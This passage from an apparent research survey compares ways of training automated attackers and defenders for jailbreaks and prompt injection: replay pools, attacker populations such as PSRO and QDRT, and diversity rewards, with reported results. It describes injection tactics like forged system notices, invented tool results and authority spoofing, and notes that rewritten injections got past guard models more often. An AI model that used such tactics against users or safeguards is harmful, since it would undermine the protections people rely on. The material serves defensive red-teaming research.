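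The attack success rate also had little room to fall. The original Gemma model completed only about a quarter of the tasks, and a weak agent can fail to carry out an injection for the same reasons it fails at its assigned tasks. Qwen3 14B's attack success rate started even lower, at 1.6%, and ARLAS brought it to 1.4%. Wang and colleagues give no AgentDojo results for Qwen without the pool.

Together, the two benchmarks give moderate evidence that the pool, as part of ARLAS, helps defend one model against attackers that try to steal private data. They do not show how much it would help against attackers with other goals or an attacker that specializes in authority spoofing.

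### Safety Self-Play stores attacks instead of attackers

Developers can also save the attacks themselves and drop the models that wrote them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, do this in Safety Self-Play, a jailbreak system in which one model plays both attacker and defender. A judge scores each answer from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance with the harmful request. The rewards are

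defender reward = (5 − score) / 4

attacker reward = 1 − defender reward

The system keeps two failure pools. One holds attack texts on which the defender's reward was below 0.5. The other holds harmful goals for which the attacker's reward was below 0.5, so the attacker can try them again with a new text. The program chooses what to replay by giving item i the priority

(1 − r_i) + √2 × √(ln N / (n_i + 1))

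where r_i is the latest reward on the item, n_i is how often the program has replayed it, and N is the number of items in the pool. The first term favors failures. The second, which comes from a method called upper confidence bound (UCB) sampling, favors items the program has rarely replayed.

In practice, the second term dominates at first. A stored attack must have scored 4 or 5, so its first term is either 0.75 or 1. In a pool of 80 attacks, the second term is 2.96 for an attack the program has never replayed, 2.09 after one replay and 0.89 after ten. An attack with a score of 4 that has never been replayed therefore has a priority of 3.71, compared with 3.09 for an attack with a score of 5 that has been replayed once. The program therefore starts by cycling through the pool, and the severity of a failure matters only after several replays.

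To test the pools, Wang and colleagues trained one version without replay and another that drew stored items uniformly. The table shows each version's attack success rate, the share of prompts that worked, averaged over six jailbreak methods.

| Defender | No replay | Uniform replay | Replay with the UCB rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
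| Llama3-8B | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral3-8B | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Uniform replay lowered the rate by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The UCB rule lowered it by about two more points on three models but by only 0.3 on Mistral. On those three models, the order of replay mattered more than replay itself, which is surprising, especially because the rule mostly takes turns. The figures are averages of three runs, but the ablation table gives no error ranges. Uniform replay did slightly better than the full system in four of the 24 comparisons, three of them on Mistral, although Wang and colleagues write that the full system always had the lowest rate.

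### How a failure pool can lose a useful attack

After each replay, Safety Self-Play replaces the item's stored reward with the new one and deletes the item if the new reward is at least 0.5. This keeps the pool small. It leveled off at about 80 items per role around step 75, and most of the early failures gradually disappeared from it.

But one good answer from the defender can remove an attack that still works. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time, the program has a 70% chance of deleting it after the first replay and a 91% chance of deleting it within two. The program does not retest deleted attacks, so if the defender later forgets how to resist one, that attack returns to training only if the attacker happens to write something similar. This is a serious weakness because the system is meant to prevent forgetting.

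The threshold also conflicts with the final test. An answer that scores 3 gives the defender exactly 0.5, so the program treats the attack as solved. The final test, however, counts a score of 3 or more as a successful attack. Requiring several good answers before deleting an attack, and retesting a sample of deleted attacks, would correct most of these errors with little extra work.

Wang and colleagues also offer reward curves as evidence that replay stops a cycle of forgetting. Without the replay pools, the attacker's and defender's rewards mirrored each other and fluctuated around 0.5. With the pools, both tended to rise. The mirroring follows from the reward formula, which makes the two rewards for one answer add up to 1. Rewards near 0.5 could mean that both roles were improving at the same speed rather than forgetting. The two averages can rise together only if they include different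 episodes, which replay makes possible by giving each role its own stored items. Testing the final defender on the earliest attacks from training would have been more informative.

### When stored attacks stop teaching the defender

A defender can run out of things to learn from a fixed set of attacks. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoDeL* with indirect injections. In one training run, they used only AgentDojo's original attacks, and attack success fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and reached zero in the remaining six. In another run, a search program kept searching for new attacks on the current defender, and success fell more slowly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds.

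The harder training produced the better defender. In the final test on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, injections succeeded in 4.2% of cases after training with the search and 9.7% after training on the fixed set. The defender trained with the search also completed more of its tasks under attack, 83.1% compared with 76.2%. A defender can therefore learn to resist every attack in a collection and still have weaknesses that the collection doesn't cover. However, this comparison used a small benchmark suite, and a large store of attacks from a trained attacker might stay useful for longer.

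CoDeL is a mixture of stored and new attacks. A language model with fixed weights proposes them, and the program keeps a tree for each task that records where each injection went, which method it used and what it contained. The tree survives from one round to the next. When the program chooses a branch to explore, it uses the score

(successes / attempts) × average delay + exploration bonus

The delay is how long the agent continues its normal work before it starts serving the attacker. The bonus favors branches with few attempts, much like the second term in Safety Self-Play's rule.

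Branches that the defender has learned to resist can be slow to lose priority, because CoDeL counts successes from the whole run. A method that worked in 40 of its first 50 attempts has a success rate of 80%. If the defender then becomes immune, the method must fail another 50 times before its recorded rate drops to 40%. Safety Self-Play makes the opposite error by keeping only the latest result. An average weighted toward recent attempts would respond faster than CoDeL's and be less sensitive to luck than Safety Self-Play's single result.

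Yang and colleagues also showed that rewriting an attack can make it succeed more often. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo injections so that the malicious instruction looked like part of a normal workflow, without changing the attacker's goal, the target tool or the place of insertion. The number of scenarios in which the attack worked rose from 3 to 10 against the hardened model Meta-SecAlign, from 7 to 16 against PIGuard, which screens incoming text, and from 4 to 26 against TSGuard, which checks the agent's actions. Replaying the original texts in training would not have exposed a defender to the rewrites.

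### Stored models or stored texts?

A saved attacker's main advantage over a stored injection is that it can write a new injection for each task. In ARLAS, the attacker reads the current web page first, so a checkpoint that learned to invent technical requirements can adapt that tactic to a flight booking or a sign-up form. A stored injection may name a button or file that doesn't exist in the next scenario. If it fails because it no longer makes sense, the defender learns little from resisting it.

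But a saved attacker's weights are frozen, so it adapts only to the scenario, not to the current defender's behavior. A saved attacker that tests drafts before submitting them, as GPT-Red does, could still adjust to the defender.

Storing the text of old attacks takes far less space than storing the models that wrote them. A model with 12 billion weights takes about 24 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 15 complete copies would take 360 gigabytes. ARLAS avoids most of this storage by training LoRA adapters of rank 128. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, such an adapter has 128 × 8,000 ≈ 1 million weights instead of 16 million, or about 6%. At that ratio, each attacker would take about 1.5 gigabytes and a pool of 15 about 23. A million injections of 200 words each would take less space than one adapter. Stored texts also save computation, because the program doesn't have to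 load an old model and generate an attack for every episode.

Both kinds of store become stale. Once the defender almost always resists an attack and completes its task, most groups of episodes with that attack give GRPO no training signal. Replaying the attack occasionally is still useful, because the signal returns if the defender starts to forget how to resist it. Difficulty weighting reduces the number of wasted episodes, as long as the program keeps testing the attacks it rarely chooses.

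A large store of past attacks can also contain very little variety. To build training sets, He and colleagues collect every successful injection from all stages of an attacker's training, including those that use tactics the attacker later abandoned. Even so, the collection from the more successful attacker, PISmith, usually produced the weaker defender. Sorting texts by tactic, as cell-based archives do, would at least show how many repeat the same idea.

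A pool of saved models can also lack variety. If an attacker relies on forged system notices throughout training, a pool of 15 of its checkpoints will contain only variations on that attack. In two of Tava's jailbreak runs, the attacker was most varied during its first updates, so a pool would have preserved some variety that the final attacker had lost. But few of those early attacks worked, so their variety may not have helped a defender much.

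## What is gained by training several attackers at once?

Replay can only bring back tactics the attacker has already used, but training several attackers side by side might supply others. In the earlier two-tactic example, forged system notices crowded out invented tool results. A second attacker with its own weights could keep using invented tool results, because the updates that favor forged notices change only the first attacker.

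This works only if something leads the second attacker to a different tactic. Suppose four copies of the attacker in the two-tactic example train separately. All four face the same success rates, so after ten rounds each uses forged notices for 98% of its attacks. Training them takes four times as much compute as training one attacker, and their attacks are no more varied.

The copies may settle on different tactics by chance if several work equally well. If there are three such tactics and each copy settles on one at random, four copies will use 2.4 different tactics on average but will cover all three only 44% of the time. Copies of one language model also start with the same tendencies, which makes them more likely to settle on the same tactic.

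Developers can keep attackers different from one another by assigning each its own tactics, rewarding them for writing dissimilar text, or training them against different opponents.

### Assigning tactics: Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming

For Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT), the jailbreak system whose archive results appeared earlier, Wang and colleagues trained four small GPT-2 models as attackers and divided 11 attack styles among them. They divided styles rather than the 14 categories of harm because an attacker can usually reuse a style across categories.

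At each step, an attacker receives an instruction to write an attack in one of its assigned styles and in a particular category of harm. Its reward is

reward = P(category) × P(style) × P(unsafe answer)

where judge models estimate all three probabilities. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of drawing an unsafe answer and an 80% chance of matching the category. If the judge is 90% sure that it uses the assigned style, the reward is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.65. If the judge gives that style only a 10% chance, the reward is 0.07. An attacker therefore gains little by switching to an easier style that belongs to another attacker.

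The program first assigns styles to the attackers at random. Every 400 steps, it samples attacks from all four attackers and reassigns the styles. The attackers take turns, and each receives the unassigned style it produced most often, until none are left. Three attackers end up with three styles and one with two. Wang and colleagues describe this as giving attackers the styles they perform well, but the program counts how often an attacker uses a style, not how often it succeeds. An attacker whose turn comes late may also receive a style it has hardly ever used.

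One of the 11 styles, pretending to be an authority figure, is the closest match to authority spoofing. Assigning styles to attackers ensures that some attacker keeps training on this one even if other styles work better.

The QDRT paper compares QDRT with two methods that train a single attacker. REINFORCE rewards success alone, while GFlowNets trains the attacker to sample attacks in proportion to their reward. QDRT also uses GFlowNets to train each of its attackers. Each cell of the table gives archive coverage, then the QD-score.

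| Target model | REINFORCE | GFlowNets | QDRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58%, 64.2 | 74%, 80.2 | 96%, 102.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58%, 63.9 | 75%, 77.0 | 98%, 93.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68%, 81.2 | 80%, 101.3 | 98%, 130.2 |

The figures are averages over five runs, and QDRT's lead is much larger than the variation between runs. The target models stayed fixed during training, so the experiment shows wider coverage of those targets but not whether a defender would benefit.

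### How much did the extra attackers contribute?

Unlike the GFlowNets baseline, QDRT has several attackers, tells them which style to use, and stores their attacks in an archive sorted by style and category. Wang and colleagues added these three parts one at a time in a test on three smaller target models. Several attackers without assigned styles beat the single GFlowNets attacker on both measures. Adding the archive improved the results further, and so did assigning styles, even at random. The complete system, which includes the draft, did best.

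Telling an attacker which style to use can widen coverage without adding attackers. In the earlier comparison, one attacker was trained only to imitate labeled examples, and its instructions named the style and category. It covered more cells than the GFlowNets attacker on all three larger targets.

They also varied the number of attackers against Gemma-2-9B. The last column shows average quality, which is the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells.

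| Attackers | Coverage | QD-score | Average quality per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 91.3 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 98% | 93.9 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 98% | 99.6 | 0.66 |

Two attackers were enough to fill nearly every cell, so going from four to eight improved only the quality of the attacks. Some of that gain may be chance, because it raised the QD-score by 5.7 points, while changing how often the program reassigned the styles, with four attackers throughout, moved the score by up to 6.6.

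The table has no row for a single attacker trained on all 11 styles with the same instructions, rewards and archive. That would be the most useful comparison, because without it readers can't tell how much of QDRT's lead comes from having separate models. The small difference between two and four attackers suggests that the instructions and archive may account for much of the lead.

### Rewarding differences: Teamplay

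Assigning tactics requires a list of them. Teamplay, a method from *Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025), doesn't need one. It trains two jailbreak attackers in tandem and adds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them to the reward, so that they search different regions of the space of prompts. If the attackers write text x with probabilities P(x) and Q(x), the divergence is

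KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is 0 when the two attackers behave identically, and grows as one writes more text that the other rarely writes. The paper reports that Teamplay and a companion technique made existing attackers more effective and more varied.

As with an entropy bonus, attackers can earn this reward by swapping synonyms. Suppose two attackers always forge system notices and choose between two synonyms at each of 20 positions. If one picks the first synonym 90% of the time and the other picks it 10% of the time, each position adds 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76 to the divergence, for a total of 35.2. Now suppose each tactic has one fixed text. If one attacker forges notices 90% of the time and invents tool results 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse, their divergence is only 1.76. The first pair earns 20 times as much reward, although only the second pair would show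 a defender two tactics.

He et al. raise the same objection to diversity rewards in injection training. Labeling each attack by tactic and calculating the divergence between the two attackers' labels would avoid the problem, but would again require a list of tactics.

### Changing the opponent: policy-space response oracles

The third approach trains each new attacker against a different mixture of defenders. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set out a general procedure for this, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). For an attacker and a defender, it works as follows:

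1. Start with one or more attackers and defenders, and measure how well each attacker does against each defender.
2. Solve this table of results for a mixture over the attackers and a mixture over the defenders, for example a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new attacker to do as well as possible against the mixture of defenders, and a new defender against the mixture of attackers.
4. Add both to the population, fill in the missing results, and return to step 2.

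The three-tactic model from the discussion of replay shows how this finds neglected tactics. A tactic works 10% of the time on a defender trained only against that tactic and 60% of the time on one never trained against it. The table omits new policies that repeat old ones.

| Attackers' tactics | Defenders' practice | Attack success at equilibrium | Next useful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | Notices | 10% | Attacker using tool results |
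| Notices, tool results | Notices | 60% | Defender practised on tool results |
| Notices, tool results | Notices, tool results | 35% | Attacker using confirmations |
| All three | Notices, tool results | 60% | Defender practised on confirmations |
| All three | All three | 43% | None |

In the third row, the defender mixture is half one specialist and half the other. False confirmations work 60% of the time against both, so a new attacker gets the most reward by using them. Even without a diversity reward, it differs from the older attackers because the defenders already resist the older tactics.

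PSRO includes simpler methods as special cases. If all the weight goes to the newest opponent, each side trains only against the other's latest policy. If every saved opponent gets equal weight, the result is fictitious play, which is close to what ARLAS does for its defender.

The method that PSRO generalizes always reaches an equilibrium in two-player games where each side chooses from a fixed set of actions, but it may have to add every possible strategy first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors and the three-tactic model. If an injection game had a hundred equally useful tactics, PSRO might need a hundred attackers. Lanctot and colleagues warn that policies trained only against an equilibrium can do badly against opponents outside it, so they give every policy in the population a small minimum probability.

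According to *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019), the usual guarantees also require a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Injection training is often not zero-sum. For example, ARLAS gives both models −1 when the defender fails its task without leaking data.

Standard PSRO builds a population of attackers by training them one at a time. Lanctot and colleagues also describe a parallel version, which fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at once. Each policy trains against slightly outdated copies of the others, which makes the method faster but less exact.

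### A red-teaming game with a population

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, applied PSRO to jailbreaks. They used 3-billion-parameter models for both the attacker and the defender, and a toxicity model as the judge. In each three-round dialogue, the first attack came from a human-written dataset, and the attacker wrote the next two after seeing the defender's answers.

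Each new attacker started from the same fine-tuned model and trained against a mixture of the existing defenders. It maximized

payoff + τ × (sum of distances between all pairs of attackers)

where the distances come from the meaning of what each attacker writes, and τ sets the strength of the diversity reward. The proof that training approaches an equilibrium requires τ to shrink toward 0, so it covers how well the two sides play but does not promise that the attackers stay different.

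Over 15 iterations, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. Exploitability is the total the two sides could gain if each switched to its best reply while the other stayed the same. Nobody can search every possible attacker, so an estimate based on trained models may miss a better reply.

Ma and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender separately, each against a fixed opponent until it converged. They then tested both against models from the populations. Positive toxicity means the defender's answers were harmful on average.

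| Attacker | Defender | Mean toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained alone | −9.65 |
| From the population | Trained alone | +7.43 |
| Trained alone | Fixed | +10.02 |
| Trained alone | From the population | −6.90 |

The defender trained against a single fixed attacker was safe against that attacker but not against one from the population, which clearly shows the risk of such training. However, the population setup had more attackers than this baseline, and both sides also kept learning. Training one attacker and one defender together would have separated the two effects.

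The attackers in the population specialized to some extent. Among the five that Ma and colleagues compared, violence was the topic of 26% of one attacker's prompts and 1% to 6% of each of the others'. This is a difference in category of harm, not in tactics, and their main measure of variety is based only on word overlap. They also read the prompts and found different tactics, such as pleading for help and writing the start of the defender's answer, but they did not count how many attackers used each one.

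### AlphaStar's exploiters

AlphaStar gave its agents different opponents and trained them all at the same time. Its league had three roles:

- Three main agents, the ones meant for release, trained against past players and one another.
- Three main exploiters trained only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters trained against the whole league, to find weaknesses that all its players shared.

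In injection training, the main agent would be the defender and the exploiters would be attackers. An exploiter only needs to find one tactic that beats the current defender, even if that tactic fails against other defenders. The defender then trains against it.

Vinyals and colleagues periodically reset the exploiters to a model trained on human games. Resetting could also help with language-model attackers, since it restores whatever variety the original model had and allows the attacker to learn a different tactic. If the defender has learned to resist the old tactic in the meantime, training favors a different one.

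They tested the roles in a smaller version of the league. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo, a rating of playing strength, from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. By the standard Elo formula, a player with this 284-point advantage wins about 84% of the time. A measure of how hard the whole league was to exploit rose from 6% to 62%. This is the strongest evidence for specialized opponents, but it comes from a game with clear winners, in which the agents had an enormous amount of practice.

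The exploiters also used most of the hardware, since they made up nine of the 12 agents and each agent trained on 32 of Google's AI chips. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller-scale attempt to reproduce the league, in which a single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days. Its developers switched to an exploiter design that keeps adding opponents about as strong as the main agent.

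### Several attackers, or one trained for longer?

A developer with enough computation to train four attackers could instead train one attacker four times as long. The longer run gives that attacker more practice but also more time to narrow its range of tactics. In the two-tactic example, one attacker trained for 12 rounds uses forged notices 99% of the time and succeeds 29.9% of the time. Four attackers trained for three rounds each use forged notices 77% of the time and succeed 27.7% of the time. The four stay more varied only because each has learned less, and stopping the single attacker after three rounds would have the same effect with a quarter of the computation. A fair comparison therefore has to match success rates as well as computation.

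QDRT comes closest to a comparison with matched compute. Wang and colleagues gave every method the same number of evaluations and training steps. QDRT took about 48 hours and the single-attacker methods about 112, each on two processors, because QDRT's attackers could run in parallel. Its better results therefore did not come from using more computation. But the single attackers had neither assigned styles nor the sorted archive, so this still doesn't show whether four models are better than one. The budget may not have been equal in the test with two, four and eight attackers. Wang and colleagues call four a good balance between effectiveness and computation, which suggests that eight used more computation.

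The other studies are less informative about how much computation a population requires. Ma and colleagues held the total number of dialogues constant when they compared dialogues of different lengths. But when they compared the population with models trained alone, the population had up to 15 iterations on both sides, while the models trained alone had a single training run. AlphaStar's ablations limited training to 10 billion steps. If that limit applied to each agent, the larger leagues used more computation.

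Training a population also requires computation that a single attacker avoids. With 15 attackers and 15 defenders, PSRO's table has 225 pairings, and adding one model to each side creates 31 more. At 500 episodes per pairing, the new pairings require 15,500 episodes of testing before the next round of training can start. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these test games as the method's main computational bottleneck.

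### The missing injection experiment

No published prompt-injection study appears to have trained several attackers at once and measured whether they covered more tactics than one. PISmith, PIPETTE, *Learning to Inject* (2026) and *Climbing the Hill* (2026) each train a single attacker. OpenAI used specialized attackers to produce test sets but has not reported training a defender against them as a group.

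*CoER* (2026) comes closest to testing what is gained by training several attackers at once. It co-trains an attacker and a defender, both based on Qwen3.5-9B, in a population of current and historical versions, so at least part of its variety comes from replaying old versions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses existing Gemini models as attackers to test defenses. The most robust defender it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries but only 66% at the maximum query budget. These results show how much a larger query budget helps an attacker, but not whether training several attackers makes them more varied.

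Splitting a training budget among several attackers could be especially harmful for injection, where early successes are rare. When 1% of injections work, as in the earlier PISmith example, only 7.7% of groups of eight attempts give GRPO a training signal. With a budget of 1,000 groups, a single attacker would learn from about 77, while four attackers sharing that budget would learn from about 19 each.

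Developers could reduce this problem by giving the attackers a better start. CoER first trains its attacker to imitate 3,995 successful conversations, which two other language models produced against the original defender. Several attackers could start this way too, but if they all imitated the same conversations, they would at first rely mostly on the same tactics. Giving each attacker conversations that use different tactics from the others' would solve both problems, if someone had already found successful examples of each tactic.

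## Can paying for novelty keep one attacker varied?

Developers who don't want to train several attackers can instead add a diversity reward to a single attacker's reward for success. In the earlier two-tactic example, forged system notices worked 30% of the time and invented tool results 20%, and the attacker gave up the weaker tactic. Suppose each attack now also earns b × (1 − share), where share is the fraction of recent attacks that use the same tactic. If p is the share of forged notices, the mix stops changing when both tactics earn the same:

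0.30 + b(1 − p) = 0.20 + bp, so p = 0.5 + 0.05/b

| Size of the bonus (b) | Share of forged notices | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 100% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 27.5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 26% |
| 1.0 | 55% | 25.5% |

A bonus smaller than the gap between the two success rates only slows the collapse. A larger bonus keeps both tactics in use but lowers the success rate by a few points. This example assumes the training program can identify which tactic an attack uses. Most diversity rewards instead measure the similarity between texts, which an attacker can lower without changing its tactic.

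### Distance from earlier attacks

Curiosity-driven red teaming, a jailbreak method that Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, penalizes attacks that resemble those from earlier batches. In simplified form, with weights λ₁ and λ₂,

reward = success − λ₁ × word overlap with past attacks − λ₂ × average cosine with past attacks

An attack's reward falls as similar attacks accumulate in the history. This encourages the attacker to switch tactics while the current one still works, but it may use only one at a time.

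Averaging similarity over the whole history also misses exact repeats. If an attack has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with 999 past attacks and is identical to one more, its average is 0.5005. Its similarity to its nearest neighbor is 1, which reveals the copy.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, use a similar penalty in jailbreak training. Their system updates an attacker, a defender and an evaluator, which grades the defender's answers, in turn. The penalty compares each newly successful attack with a pool of earlier successes, by both word overlap and cosine. For a similarity of s, it is meant to be

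(11/6)^s − 1

which is 0.35 when s is 0.5 and 0.83 when s is 1. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would reverse the effect, but the text describes a penalty that grows with similarity.)

They removed the penalty, the training of the other two models, or both. The diversity score is one minus the average of the attacks' word overlap and cosine similarity. The last two columns give the share of attacks that succeeded.

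| Attacker trained with | Diversity score | Success against Nemotron-Nano-8B | Success against Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Other models learning, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Both | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |

The penalty helped, but training the other models raised the diversity score much more. This agrees with Self-RedTeam's results and conflicts with Tava's, where a changing defender only delayed the collapse. The evaluator was also changing, so some of the gain may have come from it rather than from the defender. The table has no error ranges. The diversity score also combines the same two kinds of similarity that the penalty targets, so it can't show whether the attacker used more tactics.

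The attacker trained with neither collapsed almost completely, even though its prompts demonstrated nine different techniques. Its reward did not depend on using the technique in the prompt. In Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, by contrast, an attacker loses most of its reward if it ignores the assigned style.

### Paying for each attack only once

A stricter rule would withhold the whole reward for an attack that the program has already found:

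reward = success if the highest similarity to a past attack is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The attacker would then get no reward for repeating itself, but it would also get no extra reward for differing more than the threshold requires. With a threshold of 0.9, an attack with a similarity of 0.89 would get the same reward as one with a completely new tactic.

A permanent history would also hinder co-training, because the attacker would get no novelty reward for reusing an old attack that the defender no longer resists. Developers could avoid this by deleting old entries or by clearing the history whenever the defender changes substantially.

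### A bonus for standing apart within a group

A determinantal bonus compares an attack with others from the same group instead of with the past. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, offer one as an optional addition to their jailbreak training, and only successful attacks can earn it. For two attacks whose embeddings have length 1 and cosine similarity s, the calculation starts from a table of similarities with 1 added to each diagonal entry. The determinant of this table is

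2 × 2 − s × s = 4 − s²

and gets smaller as the attacks become more alike. For one attack alone, the determinant is 2. The bonus is the logarithm of the ratio:

bonus = log((4 − s²) / 2)

The value is log 2 = 0.69 when s is 0, 0.63 when s is 0.5, and log 1.5 = 0.41 when s is 1. An exact copy (s = 1) still earns nearly 60% of the maximum. Most of the possible gain comes from reducing s from 1 to 0.5, so there is little reason to make attacks as different as possible.

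Both attacks get the same bonus, so in a group of only these two, GRPO would cancel it by subtracting the mean. The bonus becomes useful in larger groups. For nine identical attacks and one with a similarity of 0 to them, the same calculation gives each identical attack log(10/9) = 0.11 and the different one 0.69.

In practice, two attacks with the same goal rarely have a similarity near 0. In *CoFiBreak*'s measurements with one widely used embedding model, jailbreak prompts with the same harmful request and strategy had an average cosine similarity of 0.717. The average was 0.649 when only the strategy differed and 0.347 when only the request differed. For two attacks on the same request, using different strategies would therefore raise the determinantal bonus only from 0.556 to 0.582. Removing the goal from the embeddings before computing the bonus would make it more sensitive to strategy.

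Park and colleagues left the novelty bonus out of their main experiments, so their attackers' average success rate of about 98%, with three attempts per request, is not evidence for or against the bonus.

### How OpenAI rewarded varied injections

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested a diversity reward on indirect prompt injection as well as jailbreaks. They first had a language model list varied goals, then trained an attacker to achieve them.

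Each goal has an instruction and a criterion. In the bakery scenario, the instruction would be to recommend the rye bread, and the criterion would be "Does the agent's answer recommend the rye bread?" The success reward is the probability that a judge model assigns to "yes." With a separate criterion for each goal, the judge doesn't have to recognize every injection, which would be difficult because an answer that is wrong for one user may be what another asked for. The goals in the injection experiment included inserting a link or an image, using a particular phrase, answering an unrelated question, and writing in an unusual style.

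The attacker also gets a simple example attack for each goal and is rewarded for staying close to it. Since the examples differ, this discourages the attacker from using the same text for every goal. But Beutel and colleagues found that attacks for different goals could still follow the same pattern.

They therefore let the attacker write several attacks on each goal, telling it whether each one worked. From the second attack on, it receives

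diversity reward = 1 − highest style similarity to an earlier attack on that goal

The program calculates style similarity by removing the directions associated with the goals from the embeddings, then taking the cosine of what remains. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the first for the goal and the second for the style. Attacks at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have the same goal and opposite styles. Their ordinary cosine is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, but without the first number it is −1. Real embeddings don't separate goal and style so neatly. The program estimates the goal directions from example attacks, which also have a style, so it may remove part of the style too.

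The complete reward is a product:

reward = success × closeness to the example × diversity × length term

The closeness term applies only to the first attack on a goal, and the diversity term only to later ones. Because the terms are multiplied, an exact copy of an earlier attack would receive zero reward before rescaling, even if it worked. This is close to rewarding each attack only once, but without a sharp threshold.

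The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, had no safety training, and targeted GPT-4 Turbo. For prompt injection, they trained on attacks inserted into web pages and were tested on attacks in the outputs of other tools, with goals held out from training. They wrote five attacks per goal in training and ten in testing. In the table, success is the share of attacks that worked, and the ± values show variation over three training runs.

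| Attacker | Injection: style diversity | Injection: success | Jailbreak: style diversity | Jailbreak: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 2% | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success only | Not tested | Not tested | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 96% ± 5 |
| Curiosity-driven | Not tested | Not tested | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 69% ± 42 |
| Goals and examples, one attack per goal | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 32% ± 10 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 89% ± 5 |
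| Several attacks, overall diversity reward | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 42% ± 4 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 86% ± 9 |
| Several attacks, style diversity reward | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 35% ± 3 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 79% ± 13 |

For jailbreaks, each addition made the attacks more varied and less successful. The injection results are less clear. Without a diversity reward, the attacker already had a style diversity of 0.56, and the style reward raised it by only 0.06, much less than the variation between runs. Rewarding style instead of overall diversity raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62 but lowered success from 42% to 35%.

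The injection scores may understate the reward's effect. Beutel and colleagues measured diversity across attacks written at the same step for different goals, but the reward depends on how successive attacks on one goal differ. An attacker that began with a forged notice for every goal and then switched to an invented tool result would earn the reward every time, yet its attacks at each step would look alike. In the samples they read, the attacker trained without the reward mostly repeated itself from step to step, while those trained with it changed their text, especially when the reward targeted style. Only the attackers trained with a diversity reward wrote increasingly varied attacks over the ten steps.

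The jailbreak attackers largely ignored their assigned goals. Success in the table means that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the target's answer, but attackers with a diversity reward achieved the assigned goal only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the attacker without one. They could earn much of their reward by getting the target to give any answer the tool would flag. The injection attackers could not do this, because their success reward depended only on the goal.

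The target and attackers are both long out of date, and OpenAI has since built GPT-Red. *CoFiBreak* adopts the idea of removing the goal from the embeddings, but it covers only jailbreaks and doesn't compare its method with Beutel and colleagues'. Newer injection studies don't settle whether a diversity reward works. Yin and colleagues reward PISmith for token entropy, not for differences between attacks. The comparison of PISmith with RL-Hammer by He and colleagues can't isolate the effect of a diversity reward, because the two attackers differ in other ways.

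### CoFiBreak's two kinds of variety

*CoFiBreak* trains an attacker to write a whole multi-turn jailbreak conversation in advance. Each conversation receives a credit for effectiveness and three for diversity:

credit = effectiveness + 0.7 × strategy + 0.21 × local + 0.21 × global

The program standardizes each part separately before adding them, because otherwise a part whose values hardly vary within a group would have almost no influence. Only conversations above a set level of effectiveness can receive diversity credits.

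For the strategy credit, a judge model labels the strategies in each turn. If p_k is the share of strategy k in one conversation and m_k its average share among the qualifying conversations in the group, the score is

−Σ_k p_k ln m_k − 0.3 × (−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

The first part is higher for strategies the group neglects. The second deducts a little from conversations that mix many strategies.

Suppose four conversations qualify, three using only strategy A and one using only strategy B. Each A conversation scores −ln 0.75 = 0.29, and the B conversation scores −ln 0.25 = 1.39. Standardizing these scores and multiplying by 0.7 gives credits of −0.40 and +1.21. These credits train the attacker to use B more often, even if all four conversations are equally effective. A reward for success alone would provide no training signal in that case.

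But using B in a single turn can earn as much credit as a complete change of strategy. If the fourth conversation used A in four turns and B in one, it would score 0.49 and the others 0.05. Standardizing would again turn these scores into +1.21 and −0.40.

The program removes information about the harmful request from the embeddings before using them to compute the local and global credits. The local score is one minus the conversation's highest cosine similarity to another qualifying conversation in the group. The global score is one minus its average cosine similarity to its nearest neighbors in a store of earlier attacks, so it also discourages the attacker from reusing one template for different requests.

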